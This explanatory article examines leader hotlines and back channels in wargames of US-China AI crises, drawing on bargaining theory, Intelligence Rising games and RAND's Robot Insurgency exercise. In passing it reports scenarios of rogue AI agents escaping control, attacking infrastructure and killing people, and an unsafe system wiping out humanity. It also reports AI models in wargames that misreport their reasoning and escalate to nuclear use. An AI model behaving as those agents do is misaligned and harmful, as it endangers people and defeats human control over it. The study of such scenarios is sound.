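# Leader hotlines and direct communication in simulated great-power AI crises

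## What hotlines and back channels are, and what a simulation can show about them

A hotline is a standing link, agreed in advance, that lets two heads of state or their staffs exchange messages quickly in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the best-known one in 1963, and American and Chinese negotiators agreed on another in 1998. Since 2020, several research groups have simulated confrontations between the United States and China over advanced or military artificial intelligence, with players acting as presidents, advisers or company heads. In some scenarios a country is about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Sometimes the players can speak directly to the other side, and sometimes they want to but can't. There is little evidence about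 what a direct line does in these exercises, and interpreting it requires some theory of why enemies believe or disbelieve each other.

### The channels and their uses

An incident channel is a working-level contact that one government uses to tell another about an accident or a dangerous event. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes a Cold War example, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow created in 1987. Their staffs worked around the clock, exchanged routine notifications and could reach each other immediately without involving a head of state. The AI incident channel that the United States announced in 2026 is another example. A back channel, by contrast, is a private, deniable route between governments outside formal diplomacy, often through a trusted intermediary. The usual example is Robert Kennedy's private meetings with the Soviet ambassador during the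 Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

The simplest use of these channels is to correct a factual mistake. According to Miller, the American working paper that led to the 1963 hotline emphasized that in a crisis one government can take an accident or an unauthorized act for a deliberate attack, and react quickly and disproportionately. In an AI crisis, a malfunctioning system might damage a Chinese network and look to Beijing like American sabotage. An incident channel suits this job well because the people on it know the technical details and can explain what happened before the matter reaches a president.

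A line between leaders can also carry a threat. Miller stresses that a hotline is only a conduit, and that a message on it can inflame as easily as calm. President Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over the hotline, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Such a threat needs a leader's authority, which a duty officer lacks.

Opening a bargain is harder than either. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling argued that two sides can keep a war limited, or end it, only if they have some way to settle the limits or the terms. A back channel has an advantage here, since a leader can float a concession through an intermediary and disown it if the news leaks. But because the offer is deniable, it commits the leader to very little, and the recipient knows this.

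Miller points out that haste can be dangerous, and that an ambiguous exchange sometimes lets a leader back down without losing face. Messages between heads of state also bypass most of the government, including officials who may hold information that the leaders lack. He quotes a 2014 study from Chatham House, a British policy institute, which concluded that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want a way out of the crisis, though this trust is the condition most likely to be missing.

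### Why a rival may not believe an offer to talk

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling traced the idea of the hotline back to Xenophon, the Greek soldier and writer of the fourth century BC. A Greek army was leaving Persia with a Persian army as escort, and each grew suspicious of the other. The Greek commander asked for a meeting. He told the Persians that he had found no sign that they meant harm, that the Greeks meant none either, and that frightened people sometimes strike first at others who never intended to hurt them. His speech contains nearly everything that modern advocates of crisis communication want to say. The Persians used the contact to kill the entire Greek leadership. Schelling attributed the mistake to the belief that trust is the only cure for a dangerous distrust. Isegoria's blog post *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026)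 reprints the passage.

The commander's assurances were cheap talk, meaning messages that honest and dishonest senders can both send because they lose nothing by sending them. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling writes of American promises to defend allies that even when a promise is true, "saying so does not always make it believed."

The political scientist James Fearon turned this into a formal argument in his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each of them $20. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side on average, so both would prefer any split between $31 and $69. A peaceful bargain always exists in this setting, and Fearon asked why rational leaders would ever miss it. His answer is that each side knows things the other does not,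 chiefly how willing it is to fight, and has a motive to lie about them. Without that motive, ignorance would not explain the war, because the leaders could ask each other.

He then showed how this affects talk. State A decides how much to take from State B without knowing how costly a war would be for B, and B either accepts the loss or fights. If B could make an announcement first, and a fierce one led A to take less, B would make a fierce announcement even if it had no intention of fighting, so A would learn nothing from it. A therefore makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without the announcement.

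A costly signal, an act or message whose consequences would deter a dishonest sender, changes the result because it carries information. Fearon's examples include mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties and making public commitments that would badly hurt a leader at home if they proved false. Schelling's chapter gives the older example of an army that burns the bridge behind it so the enemy knows it will not retreat. Neither writer thought such signals were safe. Mobilization is convincing because it raises the risk of war, and Fearon concluded that a costly signal can even make war more likely.

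Both arguments concern threats, where the hidden fact is whether a state would fight. The same reasoning applies to offers to talk, where the hidden fact is whether the rival would settle. A government that wants an agreement will ask for a meeting, but so will one that is stalling, which means proposing talks to gain time without intending to settle. Fearon's account of July 1914 contains a case close to this. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference on the quarrel between Austria and Serbia. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a sterner warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back down.

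The result about cheap talk may not hold in every case. Fearon noted that cheap talk can matter in some kinds of bargaining, and that governments which deal with each other repeatedly may have a reputation to protect. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, built a model in which a threatened state can arm, look for allies or strike first, as well as fight or back down. In that model, an adversary's cheap talk affects what others believe about its intentions. Wars can also happen because a determined state keeps quiet when speaking up would have prevented the fighting.

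The historical evidence for costly signals is weaker than the logic behind them. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser reviewed a book by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, who argued that American threats worked better when war was more expensive for the United States. Across 19 cases, Chamberlain found that threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Sechser disputed three of the Cold War successes, and counting them as failures lowers the Cold War rate to 27%.

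### Why delay looks suspicious in an AI race

A week of talks does little harm in many disputes, but in an AI race it may give the side that is ahead enough time to finish its system, or the side that is behind a chance to catch up. Either side's offer to talk can therefore look like an attempt to gain time. Schelling described this kind of situation in a passage that Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints, where he says the worst crisis is one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and to lose if it is slow.

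The political scientist Karl Mueller applied similar reasoning to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He thinks the most likely route from an AI race to war is a preventive attack, in which a state tries to halt a rival's progress before it is too late. The incentive is strongest for leaders who believe that falling behind threatens their country's survival, and Mueller thinks this belief matters more than how close the technology really is. He also expects actions to outweigh words when the two conflict. A state might then send a costly signal of good faith by pausing its own training runs, admitting foreign inspectors or, as Mueller mentions, deliberately leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack.

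A rival that sincerely intends to honor a deal may still break it later. Fearon's 1995 paper treats this problem separately from lying, because two governments may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain once circumstances change. In an AI agreement, the fear is defection, where one side secretly breaks the agreement while appearing to keep it, and a phone call does little to address that.

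An illustration with invented numbers shows how much an offer can achieve. Suppose American officials think it equally likely that Beijing is sincere or stalling, so that their prior belief in its sincerity is 0.5. A sincere rival always proposes talks. A staller proposes them 90% of the time. When the proposal arrives, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

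0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

The officials have learned almost nothing. Now suppose the offer comes with a step, perhaps a verified pause, that a sincere rival would always take and a staller would take only 20% of the time. The same formula gives

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

Whether 0.83 is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose waiting on a staller brings a loss of C_s and attacking a sincere rival brings a loss of C_w. If the officials believe the rival is sincere with probability q, the expected loss is (1 − q) × C_s from waiting and q × C_w from attacking, so waiting is better when q exceeds C_s / (C_s + C_w). If losing the race is three times as bad as a needless attack (C_s = 3 and C_w = 1), the threshold is 0.75. The bare offer leaves the officials' belief below that threshold, so attacking is still the better choice, but the offer with the costly step raises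 it enough that they should wait.

With these costs, the bare offer changes the decision only for officials whose prior was already between about 0.73 and 0.75. The costly step works from any prior above 0.375, but a sincere government may also balk at it. If half of sincere rivals would refuse it, belief rises only to 0.71 and the officials attack.

The threshold depends heavily on C_s, and experts disagree about C_s. In another chapter of the 2025 collection, Fearon argues that AGI would not let any state disarm or conquer a well-prepared nuclear power, so fear of a rival getting there first justifies less than many people think. Officials who accepted this would set C_s lower. If they thought the two losses were equal, the threshold would drop to 0.5 and even the bare offer would be just enough.

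Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, works through the same kind of calculation for a threat. In his example, the threat raises the opponent's estimate of the chance that the threatener will fight from 25% to 50%. He does not claim that real decision-makers reason this way. He also distinguishes whether a commitment is genuine from whether the opponent believes it, which many writers confuse. Hitler was bluffing when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and the French believed him. Likewise, an opponent may reject a sincere offer as false or believe an insincere one.

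### What each kind of simulation can reveal

Most of the AI exercises are tabletop exercises, discussion-based simulations in which people play officials and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. In a one-sided exercise, everyone plays the same government and the rival exists only in the script. This format can show whether and how early players want to contact the other side and whom they would send, but not whether the message would work, because any reply from Beijing and any calm that follows are the organizers' guesses.

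In a multi-team game, different people play the rival governments or companies and can respond to one another. Players can lie to and deceive each other, which makes this the most natural place to study belief. However, they can talk more easily than real leaders, because the rival leader may be in the next room, speaks the same language and is perhaps a colleague. Everyone in effect has a hotline, so the game gives little idea of what happens without one. Reputation also matters less in the endgame, the last turns of an AI race game, when one or more teams are about to build the most powerful system in the game. A player who breaks a promise on the final turn will not have to deal with the victim afterward.

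A scripted expert experiment puts many specialists through the same crisis, often with one detail changed between groups, and records what each person or team chooses. Researchers could, for instance, tell only half the teams that a hotline exists and compare the two groups' choices. But the events follow the script whatever the players decide, so no real negotiation takes place, and a player gives up nothing by selecting "open talks" from a list of options.

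With AI models as players, researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times, add or remove a channel, and keep every message. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue for such work. They also warn that models invent facts, respond to small changes in wording and misreport their own reasoning. In their Napoleonic wargames, the models playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. Running the same model a thousand times does not remove its biases. League and Dawson also simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The models found ways to avoid war in two versions but used nuclear weapons in a third, after the designers had told one side to resolve the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a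 few times and do not claim to know the cause. Still, telling a player to win may determine how willing it is to talk.

Their criticism of wargames with human players is at least as serious. Most of the games they reviewed, including most of those that designers called analytic, lacked adequate measures of statistical significance, enough control runs and a proper account of error. Players have different backgrounds, their moods change from day to day, and games push them toward action more strongly than holding real office does.

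The lack of controls is the most serious problem for studying channels. If players use a hotline in three of four games, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 99%. And if the crisis eases in those three games, nobody can tell whether the hotline helped unless other teams have faced the same crisis without one. The push toward action may also lead players to send messages rather than wait for replies, since only sending counts as doing something.

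With evidence of this quality, it helps to separate what players did, what they told the organizers they wanted, and what an analyst infers afterwards. For both games and real crises, the analyst can then ask whether a channel existed or people only wished for one, who used it and when, whether the other side believed the message, and whether the crisis eased.

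## Late negotiations in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a multi-team game in which players run the American and Chinese governments and the technology companies racing to build the most advanced AI. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed it to explore possible futures and to warn decision-makers about the dangers. The game's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists five versions, including an online role-play, a board game for teaching and a free-form exercise for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The players sit in one room or share video calls and private messages, so when the American and Chinese teams fail to reach a deal, the reason can't be the lack of a hotline.

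### How a game runs

The usual game has four teams, often of two or three people each: the United States, China and one company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slide deck that introduces the rules to players, describes a game of four to six rounds of about half an hour each. Two rounds cover four years, so each minute of play represents more than three weeks.

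Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe the sequence of play in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. Teams first negotiate with one another, then commit to their actions, and a facilitator, who acts as referee and narrator, tells them how the world has changed. Each team takes two actions a round, at least one of them public, and can try almost anything its real counterpart could do, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or blockading Taiwan. It also assigns its researchers to projects, openly or in secret. No team knows what the others have chosen until the facilitator resolves all the actions together, using dice where the result is uncertain.

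A team wins by safely building AGI or a comparable collection of specialized AI services, or by leading every other team by three points in military power, cyber power, soft power or budget for a full turn. Everyone loses if a team deploys one of the most advanced systems without enough safety work, or if the global stability score reaches zero. That score starts at seven out of ten and can fall to two or three by the fourth turn. A dice roll determines whether a deployment is safe. If two teams deploy on the same turn, each rolls separately, and everyone loses if either roll fails.

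### What happened when the rivals negotiated

The main evidence is *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), which draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. Its data are the memories of three facilitators, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox. Each wrote answers to three broad questions, and together they sorted the answers into groups in a session led by Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated. The facilitators had filled in written records for only 17 of the games, so the paper mostly describes events as happening "often" or "usually" and gives few counts.

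In games where both governments left the race largely to companies, American firms tended to pull ahead and neglect safety, which sometimes provoked a violent Chinese response. Talks between the two states were more common in games where the facilitators thought players portrayed the leaders more realistically. In those games the race often led to negotiations near the end, when little time was left, and the two states usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. Sometimes they drafted a hasty agreement, but often someone then broke it, leading to cyberattacks or military conflict in the game's last minutes.

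Some of these late talks followed a theft. The facilitators found it surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power and could steal the first bloc's work. A theft on the final turn immediately changed the race. In some games it led to attacks, and in others to negotiations. Sometimes no team reacted, and both blocs went ahead and rolled for safety. An offer of talks made just after such a theft can easily look like stalling.

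In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its AI system. For example, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyber operation against Alphabet after learning what it was building. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the runner-up feels justified because, without a treaty that protects other states' independence afterward, the winner's system looks like a threat to their existence. Military conflict never improved an endgame. It destroyed data centers and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to deploy in a hurry.

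Players also lied often. In most games, teams used underhanded tactics in private while criticizing the same conduct in public. The facilitators list theft of AI models or research secrets among the most common events in all the games, and the victims often learned of it only near the end. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the study's preprint, adds in its executive summary that even with an agreement to slow down, "ensuring trust is difficult and deception is common".

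Companies were another route between the blocs. Company players spent a good deal of the negotiation phase trying to persuade both their own government and the rival one that AI and AI safety mattered. Chinese government players also approached American companies about safety. The facilitators do not describe these contacts as back channels or report whether any company relayed an offer between the two governments, but one with business in both countries could plausibly do so.

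Agreements also had to survive American elections, which the facilitator decided every second turn by rolling a die, taking account of events in the game. In the facilitators' experience, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing agreements with other states. They say the size of the disruption depended on how players portrayed the new president, and that even American players were poor at switching from one party's president to the other's. The role-playing may therefore partly explain the disruption.

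The best outcomes came when players recognized the size of the problem early, built trust over years of game time and eventually signed treaties with strict verification of both states and companies. Pausing development before anyone reached AGI also often helped, although the facilitators thought it perhaps less realistic. No team that was ready to deploy the most advanced system ever held back because of safety worries, though the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Even when players kept to a treaty, the game typically ended with a dice roll representing the remaining difficulty of making the technology safe and governing it.

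### A treaty and a secret question

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in treaty negotiations. The United States and China lead the talks, the companies support the result, and the parties announce an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to defect, and tells them how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much effort the parties put into verification. Usually at least one party with large research resources defects.

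That last finding sounds worse than it is. An agreement with four parties has four chances to fail. If each party independently kept its word 80% of the time, the chance of at least one defection would be

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59.

The statement that "usually at least one" party defects is compatible with a game in which most players honor most treaties. The chance of at least one defection reaches one half when each party defects only about 16% of the time. This does little to protect the world in the game, since a single defector with enough researchers can finish the system alone. But it matters for judging whether to trust a rival leader's promise. The facilitators also write that only a few games produced such an agreement, and they don't say how many.

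The question may encourage cheating. In an ordinary turn, a team has to think of breaking a promise and then secretly assign researchers to do it. The defection check raises the idea with every party, privately and at the same moment, in a game that people play partly for excitement. But teams also cheated without being asked. In another of the paper's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before all the safety research is complete, then secretly breaks it. Since the check is optional, the facilitators could have compared treaties with and without it, but the paper contains no such comparison.

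In one online game, as several players later recalled in writing, the American team spent the early turns seeking a halt to research on more capable AI. China, Alphabet and Tencent agreed, and each government promised to police its own company. When American and Chinese forces clashed off Taiwan, the fighting stopped quickly because the AI agreement could not move forward without peace. But nobody was assigned to check compliance, and companies that no player controlled continued the forbidden research.

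The signed text also lacked a line in which China promised not to hack and gave up a point of cyber power. The Chinese player had left it out while copying out a second draft under time pressure, and the American player signed without noticing. The Chinese player later cited this as an example of sneakiness, but said they had not foreseen how useful the omission would be.

China's cyber power then grew until China threatened to win the game. The American team told Alphabet that it would ignore the company's research on cyber weapons, which the treaty forbade. Alphabet also started the research that led to AGI, and did so publicly because its player had not understood how to keep the work secret. China attacked the company's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. The American player said that years of diplomacy fell apart in about ten minutes, regretted having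 compromised so easily for a slim chance of winning, and wished that the game had offered a victory everyone could share.

### Did the talks fail because they were late?

The facilitators advise starting negotiations early. Their evidence fits that advice, but it also fits the explanation that the teams' goals were incompatible and they would have failed even with more time. A hotline that gets leaders talking a year sooner might help a lot if lateness is the problem, but it would not change the result if the problem is incompatible goals.

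In earlier work by the same team, Avin and colleagues reported in 2019 that agreements were easier when cooperation began early and players kept it going. Agreements were also easier when players were already inclined to cooperate or recognized a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion. Such threats tended to appear late in the game, and in some cases they led players to excuse earlier sabotage and espionage. These observations carry less weight than the later study because they came from a small number of games on a system still under development. They do suggest that negotiations that start late can still succeed when both sides fear the technology more than each other.

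Selection also makes it hard to tell whether early talks help. Players who are inclined to cooperate will probably start talking in the first round, and their games will go better whatever the timing. Players who distrust each other put off talking until they have no choice. Comparing the two groups therefore makes early talks look effective even if timing had no effect. To isolate the effect of timing, the organizers would have to decide who talks when, for instance by giving some teams ten minutes for the last negotiation and others an hour.

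The rules create a conflict of interest. Teams have separate victory conditions and no joint one, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. The game isn't entirely zero-sum, because everybody loses in a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each bloc has a system with a 70% chance of being safe. If both deploy, the probability that both systems are safe is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A joint project needs only one roll, so it succeeds with probability 0.7. Both blocs should prefer the joint project if each expects a fair share of the result.

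Suppose the deal on offer is for one bloc to stand aside while the other deploys. A good ending in which both have their own systems is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a good ending under the rival's system is worth v. If each system has a 0.7 chance of being safe, standing aside is worth 0.7 × v and racing is worth 0.7², or 0.49, so the bloc will stand aside only if v is greater than 0.7. For any chance of safety s, it compares s × v with s², so v must be greater than s. The safer the systems seem, the better the terms the bloc will want before it gives up its own. This simple model leaves out the chance that the rival attacks, but it fits the facilitators' report that strong safety work often failed to secure a good ending because the side that was behind started a conflict to avoid living under its rival's values.

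More time alone would not change this calculation, but it would help if the leaders used it to raise v by guaranteeing each other's independence, and to make those guarantees believable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see such guarantees as often necessary for a good outcome, but difficult to achieve. China, for example, could promise that Western states could still build their own systems after it had won the race, and then break that promise. Their solution involves technical restrictions inside the AI systems and outside oversight of their development, which would require the two governments to cooperate on their most sensitive technology. They could not arrange this in the last half hour of a game, or by telephone in the last week of a real race.

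So players probably cheated because their interests clashed, and they had only promises to rely on because they negotiated late. The game with the missing line in the treaty supports this reading, since its players started early and talked for years of game time but still had no way to check compliance when China came close to winning. Across the 43 games, the evidence that lateness was a separate cause is weak.

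### How much the games can prove

The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, decided how actions turned out, and wrote the paper using their recollections. They acknowledge that these recollections are not independent, because they swapped lessons between games. A facilitator can also affect a crisis directly. In the online game described above, the facilitator told the Chinese player in a private call that other countries would condone a military attack on the United States. The player had already imagined invading as a fantasy, but had seriously considered only anonymous cyberattacks.

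In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at meetings of the Effective Altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Even if such players cannot cooperate, real leaders might not do worse, because they have advisers, allies and voters, and must live with the consequences of their decisions. Avin and colleagues also encouraged players of the early free-form games to take an unlikely action now and then, so that about one action in ten would be something they gave a 10% chance of happening in reality. This helps explore strange futures, but it makes the frequency of dramatic endings hard to interpret.

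None of the 43 games took place in China. Twenty-one were in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight entirely online. The players came mainly from Europe and North America and were more comfortable playing Western roles. A Chinese team's distrust of an American offer therefore mostly reflects what Western players expect Beijing to think. The same limitation applies to the facilitators' observation that the players representing China were more consistent and safety-minded than those representing the United States.

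Press accounts from 2025 add detail about the games but describe no negotiation. In August, Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. He later told the players that an AI catastrophe was only a matter of time unless they found a way to collaborate, but they kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a system that it was not sure was safe, and the system wiped out humanity. The article mentions no direct bargaining between the American and Chinese teams, although a short report of a long session may omit it. In this session, an explicit warning from the moderator was not enough to produce a deal, even with the rival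 teams in the same room.

Time also points out that the game's rules incorporate its designers' belief that AI will advance quickly and be dangerous. Gruetzemacher, who moderated, told the magazine that he wanted players to feel how quickly things can go wrong. A game designed for that purpose will tend to produce endings in which things do go wrong.

In March of that year, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reported that a full game takes four to five hours and that attempts at a much shorter version had failed. It repeated the finding that governments that fall behind sometimes turn to military action, but again gave no example of the two sides talking. Gruetzemacher said that players in online games lose interest or answer their email, which is another reason for caution about the eight remote sessions.

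Gruetzemacher and colleagues said they were preparing a separate study of the game's influence on players, based on surveys and interviews. Players' own reasons for distrusting an offer would be useful, because the facilitators could see that an agreement had failed but often had to guess why. The 2025 paper leaves out the games that used a "policy tree", a mechanic introduced in 2023 and based on newer research into ways of governing advanced AI. If written records of those games exist, they could show whether teams with better policy options reach agreements sooner or keep them longer.

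## US officials who wanted a back channel to Beijing in RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In Intelligence Rising, the American and Chinese teams could talk whenever they liked. RAND, an American policy research organization, runs a series of tabletop exercises called Day After AGI that has no Chinese team. All the participants advise the same American president, so the exercises show only the American side of any contact.

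Rich Girven, who works on the series, wrote in October 2025 that RAND had run 52 sessions over the previous year, using nine scenarios, including Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise. Players had spent more than 1,400 hours in these two-hour sessions, an average of about 13 people per session. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. The most detailed evidence about contact with China comes from four runs of Robot Insurgency that began in spring 2025, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025).

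### Two hours as the president's advisers

Each session has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the Robot Insurgency runs, they played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security advisor, who convenes the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate the person who holds it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that world politics has changed little by then.

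A session has two turns. In each one, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. The players then ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response to the president. The crisis usually gets worse in turn 2. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to look back at their turn 1 choices.

RAND's researchers want to learn what judgments players try to make, what capabilities they wish they had, and what plans they wish someone had already written. A notetaker records what players ask for and what their discussion implies they need, and analysts later look for themes across the runs. This method collects wishes well, but a player who asks for a back channel to Beijing doesn't have to defend it before Congress or give up another request to get it.

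RAND's "The Day After" exercises predate its work on AGI. RAND used them to study nuclear proliferation before it applied them to attacks on information systems, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. The information systems project already included both national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry.

Of the 50 people who took part in the four Robot Insurgency runs, only 17 were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, nearly half of them junior. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, while the third run had one official and 11 analysts. The wish for a back channel to Beijing came up in every run, which is more interesting because a group of officials and a group made up almost entirely of junior analysts both expressed it.

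### Who attacked Los Angeles?

In turn 1, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. The fictional intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but can't say who is responsible.

In all four runs, the players debated who the likely culprit was, because the rest of their response depended on the answer. The table shows how their preferred approach changed with the suspect, according to Smith and colleagues.

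| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Place of China in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Essential partner |

Players thought the United States could hardly rush forces toward Taiwan to forestall China while asking China to cooperate closely against an AI agent loose in both countries' networks. In turn 2, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. A group that had recommended mobilizing against China in turn 1 would then need help from the government it had just threatened.

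Players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was busy with the cyberattack. Deterrence and cooperation are partly compatible. A government can warn a rival not to take advantage of the crisis and still ask it for technical help, and Miller's account of the Cold War hotline shows that one line can carry both kinds of message. A large mobilization would conflict with cooperation because Beijing would see it and have to respond.

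Players found some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. The players would strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A call asking Beijing what it knew is not among these responses, and it would carry some risk because it would reveal to a guilty Chinese government that Washington was unsure who was responsible.

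Invented numbers show why attribution mattered so much and how little a call alone would settle. Leave the terrorists aside, and let p be the probability that China is the attacker. Suppose that mobilizing costs nothing if China is guilty and 10 if an AI agent is, because it wrecks the cooperation the United States needs. Seeking cooperation costs 6 if China is guilty and nothing otherwise. Taking only the no-regret steps costs 3 in either case, because the delay does some harm. The expected costs are then

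mobilize: 10 × (1 − p)  
cooperate: 6 × p  
no-regret steps only: 3.

Cooperation is best when p is below 0.5 and mobilization is best when p is above 0.7. Between those values, the players should strengthen their defenses and wait.

Suppose they start at p = 0.6 and Beijing calls to deny everything. An innocent government would certainly do this, and a guilty one would do it perhaps 95% of the time, so the denial lowers p only to

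0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4) ≈ 0.59.

The best choice doesn't change. But suppose Washington asks Beijing for records of the attack's effects on Chinese networks. An innocent China would always send them, while a guilty one could fake them convincingly only 20% of the time. If convincing records arrive, p, the probability that China is guilty, falls to about 0.23 and cooperation becomes the best choice.

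But records like these would expose weaknesses in Chinese networks, and an innocent government might refuse to hand them over. If it would refuse half the time, receiving the records still lowers p to 0.375, which is enough for cooperation. Not receiving them raises p to about 0.71, just enough to make mobilization the best choice. An innocent government could therefore make itself look guilty by protecting its secrets. A channel would be safer if the two sides had already agreed what evidence they would exchange after an attack, so that neither had to improvise a request the other was likely to refuse.

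Players in all four runs looked to American technology instead. They wanted the government to be able to analyze AI-enabled attacks quickly, identify the origin or owner of an AI agent, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Better analysis would help Washington decide what to believe, but it would not necessarily convince Beijing. If the agents had come from an American laboratory, Chinese officials would have to judge whether the United States had attacked deliberately, and an American attacker would also claim to have lost control of them. The exercises had no Chinese team, so players didn't have to persuade anyone of their own innocence.

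### The channel players wished they had

In turn 2, the AI agents are spreading through the world's digital systems and have begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want. Players in all four runs said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They thought the United States should develop a back channel to Beijing on this danger ahead of time, so that both sides would be familiar with the threat and could coordinate a response through it. They also said diplomacy would be difficult to set up in the time the scenario allowed, and they wanted plans for starting international cooperation quickly.

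The players had a plausible reason for wanting the channel early. Locking down networks in two countries requires people who know which systems to shut off, who has the authority to do it and what to call the threat. American officials in the exercise lacked much of this knowledge about their own country. Players in all four runs doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, vehicles and industrial control systems, and they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Without that knowledge, a phone line to Beijing would have been of limited use.

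The players' proposals also went beyond a strict back channel. Deniability would help before a crisis, when experts from both countries might want to discuss embarrassing subjects such as how each would cope with losing control of its own AI. During the crisis, the governments would need official messages, since a Chinese network operator is unlikely to disconnect a data center because of a conversation that nobody acknowledges. A working-level incident channel could handle the technical coordination, and leaders would have to approve the most drastic steps.

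Some of those steps could look like attacks. The players considered ways to strike back at the AI agents, from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Agents that had spread around the world would presumably be running in China too. An American strike on those agents would need Chinese consent, and even a strike elsewhere might alarm Beijing if nobody had explained it first. This is perhaps the scenario's strongest case for a hotline, though Smith and colleagues don't say whether the players made the connection.

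Players also asked for better ways to understand a rogue AI's motives and communicate with it, because the agents never sent a message and players had to guess the agents' goals from their behavior. A channel to Beijing might have helped with this too, since Chinese experts would have seen other parts of the agents' behavior.

A back channel was one of many capabilities officials wanted, and it doesn't seem to have been the most urgent. Smith and colleagues single out rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan as priorities. They put the back channel last on their list of capabilities, although they don't claim that the list is in order of importance.

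All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, but with so few runs, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 40% among similar groups. The groups were also not independent tests, because the researchers deliberately built the scenario around the loss of control over AI. In turn 2, an expert told every group as a fact that uncontrolled agents were responsible, and players who accept that have an obvious reason to recommend cooperating with China. It is unclear from the published account whether the prepared courses of action included a back channel, but if they did, players may simply have approved a suggestion.

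The largest gap in the exercise is that the players' wish for a back channel doesn't show whether Beijing would answer. They could assume that a channel, once built, would work. A Chinese government might doubt the American attribution, suspect that Washington was using the crisis to get inside its networks, or leave the call unanswered until its own leaders had agreed on a position. It might also want something in return, such as looser controls on chip exports.

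RAND's researchers planned to repeat the scenario with changes, such as letting players identify an attacker quickly. Another useful change would be to give players a working channel to Beijing in turn 1, since players who could ask Beijing what it knew might recommend less aggressive steps before they had identified the attacker.

### When the AI controls the telephone network

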